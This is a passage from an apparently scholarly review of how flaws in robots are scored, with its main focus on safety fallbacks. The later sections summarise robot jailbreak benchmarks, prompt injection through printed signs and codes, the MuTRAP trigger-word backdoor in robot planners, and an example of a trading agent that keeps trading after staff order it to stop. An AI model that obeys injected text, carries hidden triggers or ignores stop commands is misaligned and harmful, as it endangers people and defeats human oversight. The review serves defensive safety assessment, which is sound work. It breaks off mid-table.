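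It is still useful when nobody knows how good the fallback is, which may be common. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity. If a robot obeys strangers and its maker cannot show that those strangers cannot interfere with the fallback, an assessor should provisionally treat the flaw as level 4. The maker is in the best position to prove otherwise because it has the wiring diagrams.

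## Published scoring systems and how they treat physical harm

Most people who report or repair security flaws rate severity with CVSS by default. A US government advisory council created it in the early 2000s for ordinary software, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, now maintains it. Other groups have added safety terms to CVSS, written supplements for particular industries, or built new systems. Some of these systems capture part of the difference between level 1 and level 4.

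Two invented flaws in the same robot arm make the systems easier to compare. The arm moves parts around a workshop where people come and go. The camera flaw lets a stranger watch the arm's video feed. The controller flaw lets a stranger rewrite the arm's safety controller, including its speed limit and the distance at which it stops for a person. An attacker can exploit either one over the internet, without a password or any mistake by the victim. The camera flaw is level 1. The controller flaw is level 4 because an attacker can disable the fallback, but the arm's ordinary program still keeps it away from people until something else goes wrong.

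### How CVSS produces a number

An assessor using version 3.1 makes eight choices, which Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, set out before testing how consistently people make them. Four choices describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the damage, each rated high, low or none:

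- Confidentiality: how much restricted information the attacker can see.
- Integrity: how much data the attacker can change.
- Availability: how far the attacker can stop the system from working.

The remaining choice, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it does not, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

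$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

The four letter pairs stand for the attack's position, complexity, required privileges and user interaction. An easy attack over the internet has weights of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.887. $C$, $I$ and $A$ are each 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none.

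The camera flaw causes only a high loss of confidentiality, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 and its score is 7.5. The controller flaw causes a high loss of integrity. The three kinds of loss carry equal weight, so it has the same impact and also scores 7.5. Both flaws are rated "high", the band from 7.0 to 8.9, just below "critical".

An intruder who can alter every document on a file server also causes a high loss of integrity, and the score is again 7.5. The formula has no input for what the altered data controls, so a corrupted spreadsheet and a corrupted speed limit get the same score.

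The scores can even put the five levels in the wrong order. Suppose another flaw lets a stranger drive the arm and lock out its owner, while the safety controller still holds the arm within safe limits. This flaw is level 3, but it scores 9.1 because it causes a high loss of both integrity and availability. A flaw that only halts the arm scores 7.5. Levels 1, 2 and 4 then all score 7.5, below level 3.

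Buyers can correct some of this because CVSS lets them set how much each kind of loss matters at their site. If the workshop rates integrity as highly important and confidentiality as unimportant, the controller flaw rises to 9.3 and the camera flaw falls to 5.7. This puts the flaws in the right order, but the buyer has to express concern about injury as concern about data. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, which proposes a robot scoring system, objects that security analysts do not normally weigh safety in this way. Rating integrity as highly important also raises the score of every integrity flaw on the arm, including one that only ruins its production records.

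Some physical hazards never get a score because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applies a rule that a flaw belongs on the public CVE list only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. *EnvTrap* rearranged scenes so that ordinary robot actions became harmful, without changing the software or its data. These scenes could get a CVE number only if "integrity" were read more broadly than usual.

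### The Safety metric in CVSS 4.0

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) derives scores from expert comparisons instead of such a formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and assigned scores from the resulting order. Small adjustments then separate the combinations within each group.

Assessors now rate the damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system that suffers. The boundary between the two matters for robots. A part that serves only one product belongs to that product, as in FIRST's example of a database that exists solely to run a smart speaker. By the same reasoning the safety controller belongs to the arm, and the controller flaw damages no other computer. The camera flaw and the controller flaw therefore fall into the same group, equally far below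 its top, and receive the same base score. (The base score is the part that describes the flaw itself, wherever people use the product.)

FIRST added a metric for injury, named Safety, to CVSS v4.0. The metric reduces four injury categories from the functional safety standard IEC 61508 to two values.

| IEC 61508 category | Definition | Value of the Safety metric |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple loss of life | Present (P) |
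| Critical | Loss of a single life | Present (P) |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more persons | Present (P) |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Negligible (N) |

The metric defaults to Not Defined (X) when a supplier has not assessed it. Suppliers do not have to provide a value, and the score stays the same whichever value they choose. FIRST warns readers not to take a missing value as evidence that a flaw is safe.

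A second route does change the score. Buyers who know that a flaw could injure someone at their site can rate the integrity or availability damage to other systems with a value also named Safety, which ranks above "high". FIRST restricts this value to flaws that affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system and have major injury or worse as a predictable result. The controller flaw can qualify, and its score then rises above the camera flaw's. A supplier cannot do this with the base score alone, because the base score has no Safety value.

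Whether safety counts in CVSS 4.0 therefore depends on who is scoring, and buyers may rarely adjust the score. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys predicted in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management* that organisations without the staff to fill in such fields would use the supplier's score. Among the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed about earlier versions, 55% used the optional scores at work. These users were professionals, many of them in large companies, and a family with a household robot is much less likely to recalculate a score.

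The Safety metric is also coarse, since a broken leg and several deaths both count as Present. It measures the injury that would follow without recording whether a barrier stands in the way, so assessors have to decide how to account for barriers. If a force limit would reduce a hijacked arm's blow to a bruise, Negligible is a fair rating, and in that case the metric separates level 3 from the levels above it. The controller flaw is harder to rate because it injures nobody until the arm's ordinary program also makes a mistake, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether that injury is "predictable".

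### A safety term for robots

The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System of 2018 puts injury directly into the number. It keeps most of the CVSS 3 formula and adds a safety term $H$ to the impact:

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A) + 1.2H]$$

$H$ is 0.35 if the flaw could endanger people, 0.15 if it could endanger only the surroundings, and 0 if it has no safety consequences. A danger to people adds 6.42 × 1.2 × 0.35, or about 2.7 points. The camera flaw stays at 7.5. The controller flaw reaches 10.18, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

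This is the clearest separation in any of the numerical systems, but the term has a serious weakness because $H$ is also 0 when the safety consequences are unknown. A researcher who finds a flaw in the one robot they bought, and cannot tell what the safety controller would do, must score the flaw as if it were harmless. Under the five levels, the same doubt about a robot that obeys strangers leads to a provisional level 4.

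The cap can also give flaws of different severity the same score. The level 3 flaw lets a stranger drive the arm while its safety controller still works. If the assessor decides that a moving arm could endanger people, that flaw also scores 10.0, as would a level 5 flaw. The system usefully separates robots that could hurt someone from robots that could not, but its scores reveal little about the state of the fallback.

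Two other changes affect how easy an attack is rated. CVSS 3 gives all attacks that need physical contact a low weight of 0.2, on the assumption that computers sit in locked rooms. The robot system raises this weight to 0.62 for machines in public places, such as an information robot in an airport, and to 0.4 for those in places with restricted access, such as a hospital. This correction is sensible because anyone can touch a robot in a departure hall.

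The other change is a multiplier for age, which rises to 1.5 once more than three years have passed since someone first reported the flaw. It is meant to penalise makers who leave old flaws unrepaired, but it can rank an old camera leak above the loss of the safety controller, even though the leak has become no more dangerous with time. A camera flaw of that age scores 9.5, while a new controller flaw that requires physical contact in a restricted area scores 8.2. The paper also gives the multiplier for flaws between one and three years old as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places.

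The paper tests the system on only four examples and supplies its own ratings for each. One example, a slow telepresence robot that the paper describes as posing little danger, still scores 10.0. The examples show that the formula gives different scores from CVSS, but testing its accuracy would require an independent judgement of how dangerous each flaw was.

### Harm categories without a single score

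SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a score. Its developer is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* defines four values for the tree's safety branch: negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. As in CVSS 4.0, the names and the thresholds for bodily injury come from IEC 61508, but CERT/CC keeps the four values separate.

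It also defines harm more broadly, covering physical injury, the burden on operators, the system's own resilience, environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm. The worst of the six determines the rating, but not every kind of harm can reach every value. Psychological harm, for instance, can be rated no higher than marginal.

The entries for system resilience come closest to describing a safety fallback. A small reduction in built-in safety margins is rated negligible. The rating is marginal if the safety margin is "effectively eliminated but no actual harm" follows, or if functions that support safe operation fail. This marginal entry nearly defines level 4 and fits the controller flaw well. When the fallback is a human operator, the rating is critical if keeping the system safe is beyond the operator's abilities and adverse conditions result. A quadruped that falls before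 anyone can react could therefore rate higher than an arm that has lost its protective stop, even though both have lost their fallback.

The ratings for privacy leaks are less intuitive. A leaked camera feed that leaves several people in need of counselling is rated negligible. If the distress spreads to whole populations, the rating rises to marginal, the same as for the arm with no safety controller. CERT/CC deliberately counts psychological well-being as part of safety, but a reader who sees only "marginal" cannot tell whether the problem is a leak from thousands of bedrooms or a robot that will not stop.

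The car industry avoids this by keeping its categories separate. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, divides damage into safety, financial, operational and privacy categories. Assessors rate the damage in each category as severe, major, moderate or negligible. If the invented camera flaw affected a car, it could be rated severe for privacy and negligible for safety. A flaw that let someone rewrite the car's emergency braking could be rated severe for safety, since people might die. The standard therefore includes the separate privacy assessment that the five levels need. Its safety ratings draw on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and describe how badly people could be hurt.

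Assessors of medical devices have faced a similar problem for longer. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, observed that CVSS does not prompt assessors to consider a device's essential performance or to connect a flaw to patient safety. Under a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it wrote a supplement, the *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. The rubric does not change the CVSS formula, but guides assessors' choices with structured questions, flow diagrams and examples from real types of device. Assessors record their reasoning in a longer string of codes, so that a reader can see the decision behind each rating (FDA workshop presentation, 2019).

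The FDA approved the rubric as an official development tool in October 2020. The approval covers urgent disclosures about devices already in use, and the FDA expects assessors to publish the string of codes with every score. The supporting evidence came from two series of trials, the first with two makers of infusion pumps. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, reports that half the severity rankings changed in the trials and that experts preferred the new ones. A change that large suggests the rubric's questions affect the rankings. Expert approval is a weak test, however, when the experts know which method produced each ranking.

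For a surgical robot, the rubric would make an assessor consider how a rewritten safety controller could affect the patient, but the result would still be a CVSS 3.0 score. The extra information about patient safety is recorded in the codes, so someone who sorts flaws by score will not see it.

### AI agents and household robots

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security, has a newer scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents, meaning AI that pursues goals by using software tools. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds ten factors that can amplify an agent's risk.

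OWASP's list of ten core risks includes misuse of tools, manipulation of memory and insecure interaction with critical systems. None of the ten is specifically about injury by a robot. The discussion of tool misuse covers a missing kill switch, and OWASP warns that a software command is inadequate if the agent can ignore it. In its example, a trading agent keeps placing risky trades after staff order it to stop, and they have to disconnect it from the network by hand. This fallback failure puts money at risk. OWASP recommends a switch that works independently of the agent, which robot engineers also favour.

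Some research scales from 2025 and 2026 cover physical action, including *ANNIE*, *LEASH* and Sabouri's consequence ratings for quadrupeds. They grade what a robot does or what a type of attack could lead to, so a manufacturer would have to adapt them to rate a specific reported flaw.

The robot maker ECOVACS rates vulnerability reports on its own scale. The tiers are critical, high, medium, low and informational, and the critical tier has no entry for injury. The camera flaw is rated high because it gives access to private information on a device over the internet. The closest entry for the controller flaw is bypassing the owner's authorisation from a distance to perform sensitive operations, which is also rated high, so the two flaws are rated equally, as they are under CVSS. The controller flaw would become critical if it also allowed full control of the device and the theft of private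 data.

The scale grades loss of function more carefully. A flaw that permanently disables a device is critical if an attacker can exploit it remotely and high if the attack is local. A temporary crash is high if caused remotely and medium or low if caused locally. These distinctions reflect what a customer would complain about, which is reasonable for a small vacuum cleaner that can hardly hurt anyone. The scale would suit a robot lawnmower less well, since disabling its blade stop matters far more than a crash.

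ECOVACS also downgrades flaws in devices it no longer supports to informational, unless they are critical. A high-severity flaw in an old machine's safety controller could therefore drop to the bottom of the scale, even though the blade or motor would be just as dangerous and the owner would be less likely to get a fix.

### The two flaws side by side

The table applies each system to the robot arm, except for the car standard and the medical rubric, which it applies to comparable flaws in a car and a surgical robot, respectively.

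| System | Camera flaw | Controller flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 7.5 (high) | 7.5 (high) |
| CVSS 4.0 base score | Equal to the controller flaw | Equal to the camera flaw |
| CVSS 4.0 Safety, set by the supplier | Negligible | Present if major injury is predictable; score unchanged |
| CVSS 4.0 Safety, set by the buyer | Does not apply | Raises the score |
| Robot Vulnerability Scoring System | 7.5 | 10.0 |
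| SSVC safety impact | Negligible, or marginal if distress is widespread | At least marginal |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Up to severe for privacy | Up to severe for safety |
| MITRE rubric | CVSS 3.0 score, with the reasoning recorded | CVSS 3.0 score, with patient safety considered |
| ECOVACS | High | High |
| Five levels | Level 1 | Level 4 |

A flaw's place in one system does not determine its place in another, but the nearest equivalents are as follows.

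| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base scores | Confidentiality | Availability | Integrity, often with availability | Integrity | Integrity, often with availability |
| CVSS 4.0 Safety | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible if the fallback prevents major injury | Present if major injury is predictable | Present for major injury or death |
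| Robot Vulnerability Scoring System | Confidentiality | Availability | $H$ from 0 to 0.35 | $H$ usually 0.35 | $H$ = 0.35 for injury |
| SSVC safety impact | Negligible or marginal | Usually negligible | Negligible if margins shrink only slightly | Marginal, or critical if operators cannot cope | Marginal to catastrophic for major injury or death |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Privacy | Operational | Operational, perhaps safety | Safety | Safety |
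| MITRE rubric | Confidentiality | Availability, with effects on treatment | Integrity, with effects on the patient | Integrity, with effects on the patient | Integrity, with effects on the patient |
| ECOVACS | Low to high | Low to critical | Usually high; critical with data theft | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Levels 1 and 2 map onto these systems fairly easily, since information leaks and stopped machines are familiar from ordinary computing. Level 3 is harder because most of the systems grade the injury that might follow and leave the condition of the fallback to the assessor's judgement. Only SSVC has wording for a lost safety margin that has not yet hurt anyone, and it gives that condition the second-lowest of its four values. Anyone who wants the high-risk tier to start at that condition has to examine the fallback and record the result separately, because no cut-off in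 these systems will achieve it.

### How far raters agree

All these systems depend on people making the same choices from the same facts. Wunder and colleagues tested this with 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of six and a half years. Each rated four common flaws in ordinary software from a written description. The researchers focused on three of the eight CVSS choices and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean almost none.

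Agreement on Scope was close to zero. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants thought the damage stayed within the vulnerable component and 40% thought it spread, with agreement coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08. For two of these flaws, both involving malicious code on a web page, the minority's answer matches the official guidance. Participants did somewhat better on the attacker's position. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, 70% chose the officially correct answer, but the coefficient was only 0.33.

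Nine months later, 59 of them took a second survey that included two flaws they had already rated. The flaws had not changed, but 68% of these participants put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents during an assessment were more accurate. About 30% had never read them. Wunder and colleagues also summarise earlier research with similar findings. In a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi with 384 participants, 38% of ratings fell into a different severity band from the one in the US national database. Allodi and colleagues found in 2020 that security experts were more accurate than computer science students, but the experts' scores still varied widely.

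These results do not apply directly to robots. Version 4.0 no longer has Scope as a separate choice, which removes the worst source of disagreement or at least shifts it to where the vulnerable system ends and other systems begin. Wunder and colleagues also did not test agreement on confidentiality, integrity and availability, because those ratings depend heavily on context. That omission matters here because those ratings describe what happens to a robot.

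Some evidence suggests that agreement on them would be poor. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the damage, compared with at most 18 times for any other choice. When asked what availability covers, 112 of the 196 participants included access to data, and only 74 chose the correct answer. The official definition covers only the performance and operation of the affected component.

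The controller flaw shows how much such differences could matter, because three defensible readings give it different scores under version 3.1. It scores 7.5 if the assessor sees a high loss of integrity confined to the controller, and 8.6 if the assessor thinks the damage spreads to the rest of the arm. If the assessor also reasons that a rewritten controller no longer performs its function, the loss of availability is high too, and the score is 10.0.

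Nobody has run a comparable test on the five levels. They require fewer choices than CVSS, which should help, but choosing between levels 3 and 4 requires knowing about the fallback, and outsiders often don't. In a fair test, several assessors would rate the same flaws, some with the robot's safety documents and some without, and the test would measure how often they placed a flaw on the same side of the threshold between those two levels. If assessors disagreed widely even with the documents, that would count against the threshold itself.

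### The defence that CVSS measures only severity

Supporters of CVSS can reply that critics fault it for not doing something it was never meant to do. FIRST has long insisted that the score measures severity, not risk, and should not be the only basis for choosing which flaw to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the supplier's score as a starting point that assumes a reasonable worst case without protective measures. It says users should then add what they know about attackers and their own equipment.

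The reply is fair about priorities, and the five levels have the same limit. By that standard, CVSS is commonly misused. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used it to set priorities and 56% used it in risk assessment. Many knew its faults, but most still found it useful because customers and colleagues recognise the numbers.

An injury such as a crushed hand is part of a flaw's severity in any ordinary sense of the word. The FIRST specification lists threats to life, financial losses and damage to reputation as outside the scope of CVSS, yet it also introduces a metric for injury. That compromise makes sense for a system that mostly rates office software, because a supplier seldom knows whether a program will run a payroll or a ventilator. A robot maker, by contrast, knows how hard its product's arm can push and what is supposed to stop it.

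A robot maker could publish the condition of the robot's fallback next to the usual CVSS score without a new formula. Since version 3.1, CVSS has had a standard way to add metrics for fields such as safety, cars and healthcare while keeping the official ones, as SecurityWeek reported. The added metric would need to be compulsory, though. Suppliers can leave version 4.0's Safety metric blank without affecting the score, and a maker with a weak fallback would have the strongest reason to do so.

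## Laboratory experiments on cameras, sensors, model interfaces and control logic

Assessors using the scoring systems must judge the state of the fallback themselves. Laboratory experiments could inform that judgement, because researchers can attack a robot and observe the result. Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal. That goal may be a harmful plan on a screen, a simulated arm crossing a line or a drone hitting the ground, so the same 90% success rate can represent very different severities.

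Each experiment below gets the highest level it demonstrated. An unsafe movement counts as level 3 if nobody tested whether a fallback would have contained it. The rule is stricter for products that obey strangers, which get a provisional level 4 when the fallback is in doubt. Product assessors have to guard against what might happen, beyond what has been demonstrated.

### Cameras

Many camera studies count any failed task as a safety problem, even if the robot merely stalled. The team behind *ANNIE* instead defined danger by physical limits before attacking anything. They drew on the ISO/TS 15066 specification and sorted violations into three grades:

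- Critical: the arm holds a hazardous tool and comes too close to a person. In symbols, $\lVert x^{\text{tool}} - x^{\text{human}} \rVert \le T$, where the left side is the distance between them and $T$ is the safe minimum.
- Dangerous: the arm or its load moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go at the wrong moment, as when it drops a cup of hot tea during a handover.
- Risky: the arm touches something it should avoid, with nobody in its working area.

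The researchers simulated a robot arm in nine tabletop scenarios, three per grade. They attacked Baku and ACT, two models that turn camera images into movements, with 20 test runs per scenario. The average results are as follows.

| Grade | Baku | ACT | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Dangerous | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50% for the three grades, which doesn't match its detailed results. Violation rates also varied more between tasks than either set of averages suggests. Opening a box with scissors led to a violation in every run on both models, while placing a cup on a plate led to one in 10% of runs on one model and 20% on the other.

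In these attacks, the attacker alters images on their way from the camera to the model, for instance through a compromised camera or network connection, and knows the model's internal workings. In one test, using a substitute model instead of that knowledge lowered the success rate from 50% to 10%. The need for such access affects how likely an attack is, but not how severe its result would be.

The critical grade comes from the rule that a robot using a dangerous tool must stop when a person enters its space. The simulator recorded how often the arm crossed the line but had no fallback to stop it, so the result is level 3.

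A fallback might also have affected the two models differently. In the scissors task, Baku's movements changed direction abruptly (10.3 on the paper's measure), while ACT's stayed smooth (0.24). The researchers note that limits on motor speed and acceleration can counter abrupt attacks. With such limits, the two models' success rates, both 100%, might have differed.

The researchers also tried the attack on a physical UR3 arm mounted on a mobile base. The arm held a knife and was supposed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, it turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researchers had prepared the altered movements from recordings and replayed them, so the test did not show that an attacker could steer the arm live as the scene changed.

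The experiment demonstrates level 3 severity on real hardware. The paper mentions no protective stop or distance monitoring, and the experiment did not include an attempt to bypass either. In a kitchen where a force limit is the only protection, the same flaw would start at level 4, because a robot holding a knife can injure someone without exceeding the limit.

Another kind of camera attack puts a printed patch in view without tampering with the image pipeline. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used patches to cut the success rate on simulated tasks by up to 100%. Their main measure was task failure, which on its own demonstrates only level 2, because it covers both a robot that misses a mug and one that hits the person holding it.

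### Sensors for position, distance and balance

An attacker can deceive a sensor without access to the robot's computer. Some of the oldest experiments on sensor deception also provide some of the clearest evidence of severity, because the researchers used real machines and allowed the physical consequences to occur.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) used sound to disrupt drones' gyroscopes, which measure how fast a drone is turning. Flight software uses these readings to keep the drone level. Seven of the 15 gyroscope types tested gave badly wrong readings under the noise. The researchers then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

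That result demonstrates level 4. Hovering, landing and returning home all require the drone to stay balanced, so a drone that loses its balance cannot use any of its ordinary fallbacks. A human pilot cannot easily take over either, because manual commands pass through the same balancing software.

False position readings led to a milder outcome in a field test by Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), reported in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*. They sent false satellite signals to a small helicopter, and its autopilot flew it towards the ground to correct an error that did not exist. A safety pilot switched to manual control in time to prevent a crash. This is an unusually complete demonstration of level 3 because a fallback was present, was needed and worked. However, the pilot was standing by for trouble. An operator who cannot see the aircraft might not react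 in time, which would raise the same flaw to level 4.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) falsified distance readings to make driving software perceive an obstacle that was not there, succeeding about 75% of the time. In simulated driving, the car braked hard or remained stopped at a green light. Remaining stopped at the light is level 2, but braking hard in traffic is at least level 3. The danger comes from the car's own protective reaction.

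Hiding a real obstacle is worse. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed most of the lidar points belonging to an obstacle, with a success rate of 92.7%. Whether this is level 3 or 4 depends on which sensor triggers the emergency brakes. A brake that relies on the same lidar also misses the obstacle, but one with its own radar may still stop the car. The experiments show that an attacker can hide an obstacle from the driving software, which is level 3, but they did not include a separate brake.

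### Model interfaces

Attackers can manipulate robots through language, which was not possible with older robots. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard test of whether robot models accept harmful instructions. Its 18 categories of harm come from robot safety standards, Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and reports of real accidents. They fit the five levels as follows.

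| Consequence | Categories | Place on the five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and movement | Collision with people, with robots and with objects; excessive force; unsafe motion; trapping or crushing | Level 3 or above |
| Personal data | Unauthorised capture, sharing and retention; misuse of data | Level 1 |
| Obstruction | Public disruption, such as blocking a busy route | Level 2 if the stopped robot is harmless |
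| Other misuse | Discrimination, deception, pornography, hateful conduct, terrorism or weapons, theft, trespassing | Outside the scale unless the movement itself is dangerous |

None of the 18 categories covers the loss of a protective function. An instruction to keep closing a gripper on someone's hand falls under trapping or crushing, whether or not a force limit would reopen the gripper.

Yeke and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview on 590 still images, each with one harmful and one harmless instruction. The model replied "okay" or "deny" to each instruction. Without any attack, it denied 88% of the harmful instructions and accepted 98% of the harmless ones. The researchers then applied four published methods for bypassing its refusals. The most effective method succeeded 29% of the time on one collection of images and 99% on another.

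A success rate therefore depends heavily on the test set, and here it measures only a one-word reply. No robot moved, so the benchmark demonstrates none of the five levels. It reveals a weakness that could lead to level 3 if the robot has the skills to carry out the instruction and nothing else stops it.

A model may also refuse a harmful request in its reply but still produce the movements to carry it out. Liu and colleagues point to experiments that exposed this mismatch. An evaluator who scored only the reply would wrongly rate the robot as safe.

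RoboGuard, one of the defences in the benchmark, is a separate guard that translates an instruction into robot commands before judging it. Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" or "violently" sometimes disappeared in the translation. Pouring water over a table is a nuisance, but pouring boiling water over a table where somebody is sitting is dangerous. If the translation drops "boiling", RoboGuard judges the same command in both cases.

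*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark with 45 simulated scenarios and 8,100 hazardous instructions, handles this better by evaluating perception, planning and execution separately, so an assessor can see whether a dangerous instruction stopped at the plan or changed the simulated room. The worst outcome it can show is still level 3, because the simulator does not include a safety controller and so cannot show whether one would have blocked the harmful action.

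Researchers have repeatedly used prompts to bypass the refusals of robots run by language models, and in some tests this worked every time. Attackers can also exploit the model's caution with a short phrase that sounds like a safety warning, which may make the robot stop. For a wheeled robot on a flat floor, such a stop is level 2. Telling the model to distrust these warnings can make it slower to react to real ones. These weaknesses are a good reason not to use the model's own judgement as the fallback.

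#### Signs that act as orders

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes a project on misleading text placed on signs, posters and other objects, which a robot may read as instructions. According to the abstract of the project's paper, quoted in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, the researchers tested drone landing, driving, tracking from the air and a small robotic car. Changing a vehicle's decision in this way is level 3. A sign that directs a drone's emergency landing towards people would be level 4, because it would corrupt the fallback a drone often uses when something else has gone wrong.

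A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 exploited the same weakness in a robot dog. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("Hacked? No, we just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), reports that a team called BT6 influenced a Unitree Go2 through only its standard camera and microphone. The robot ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER. In one test, nearby speech made its behaviour more aggressive. In another, a printed code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

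The headline is stronger than the article, which describes no injury and gives no number of trials. Antipov is also summarising a conference talk, which is weaker evidence than a paper that fully describes its methods. On the facts reported, the highest level demonstrated is 3, because an outsider changed the robot's motion and nobody measured what would have stopped it.

Two other details in the article are relevant to level 4. BT6 found a command in the robot's software that switches off obstacle avoidance, and concluded that certain combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. BT6 also described a type of failure in which the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of what it heard earlier, so shouting "stop" may not work as a fallback. To demonstrate level 4, the team would have had to disable obstacle avoidance through the camera or microphone and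 then show the robot running into a padded obstacle that it normally avoids.

#### The toy knife at IROS

*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, October 2026) reported that a hacked robot had stabbed a "human" hand in a test presented at IROS, a large robotics conference. The research is more modest than the report, which describes humanoid robots entering homes and a near-100% success rate "across various robot models".

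In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid harmful behaviour in a small add-on that adapts a general language model to a robot's tasks, leaving the main model unchanged. A trigger word in an instruction later makes the planner write a harmful plan. Across seven language models, the attack produced plans containing every harmful step 97.3% to 100% of the time. These rates count written plans, not robot actions.

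The physical robot was a UR5e industrial arm on a wheeled base. It picked up a toy knife and made a cutting movement at a toy hand. The paper presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report the number of trials, any protective stop, or which speed and force limits were active. The demonstration is level 3, but it would be level 5 with a real knife, a real hand and no protection beyond a force limit.

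The news report is right that the flaw would be hard for an owner to notice in normal use. Without a trigger word, the seven planners gave the correct, harmless response at least 99.4% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues also ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator, and average success was slightly higher after the tampering than before it for all five models tested. In a version with ten trigger words, other words set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of tests, so someone might trigger it by accident.

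### Control logic

Experiments on control logic began before robots ran on language models. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) took over the controller of a commercial ABB robot arm. They showed that an intruder could make the arm less accurate by altering its settings, and could mislead the operator about the arm's state. Reduced accuracy can ruin products without anyone noticing. Misleading the operator is more dangerous because people rely partly on the display when deciding whether to approach an arm.

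The altered motion is level 3. A false display might raise the flaw to level 4 if staff rely on it for protection, though an emergency stop on a separate circuit would still halt the arm. The experiment did not test this with a person or dummy within the arm's reach.

Surgical robots provide better evidence about the fallback. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) interfered with the Raven II, a research surgical robot, while people used it remotely to move small blocks. They could change the operator's commands or take full control of the robot. They could also stop it repeatedly with commands that would move it too fast, which triggered its automatic emergency stop.

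The emergency stop worked as designed throughout. On a laboratory bench, the repeated stop is level 2 and the altered motion is level 3. During an operation, the repeated stop would be at least level 4 because the instrument would freeze.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, went further with the same model of robot. They altered commands after the robot's software had checked them for safety. The attack, triggered at a moment selected as critical, made the arms jump suddenly or the robot halt. This is level 4 on a physical machine, and it would be level 5 with a patient on the table, because a sudden jump would probably be over before anyone could stop the robot.

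The team then built a new check that predicted the physical effect of each command before the motors executed it. It detected and dealt with malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%. Because accuracy also reflects false alarms, this figure does not give the probability of failure. If the check missed one malicious command in ten, it would fall just outside SIL 1, the least demanding band.

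Later research looked for whole classes of error rather than single attacks. *PGFuzz* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) automatically tested three drone flight programs against written rules for how a drone should behave, including when it may release its parachute. It found 156 previously unknown bugs, 106 of which the developers acknowledged. The approach suits the threshold well because some of the rules describe fallbacks. A bug that interferes with releasing a parachute is level 4 if an outsider can trigger it, even if the drone has never needed the parachute.

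In more recent work, researchers often get into the control logic through wireless links and the software that passes messages between a robot's parts. Much of this work concerns commercially available robots and has led to public CVE entries.

### What the experiments tested

The table lists the experiments with a physical machine or a simulated one, and shows what each reveals about the fallback.

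| Experiment | Machine | Fallback | Highest level demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANNIE*, simulation | Robot arm | None in the simulator | 3 |
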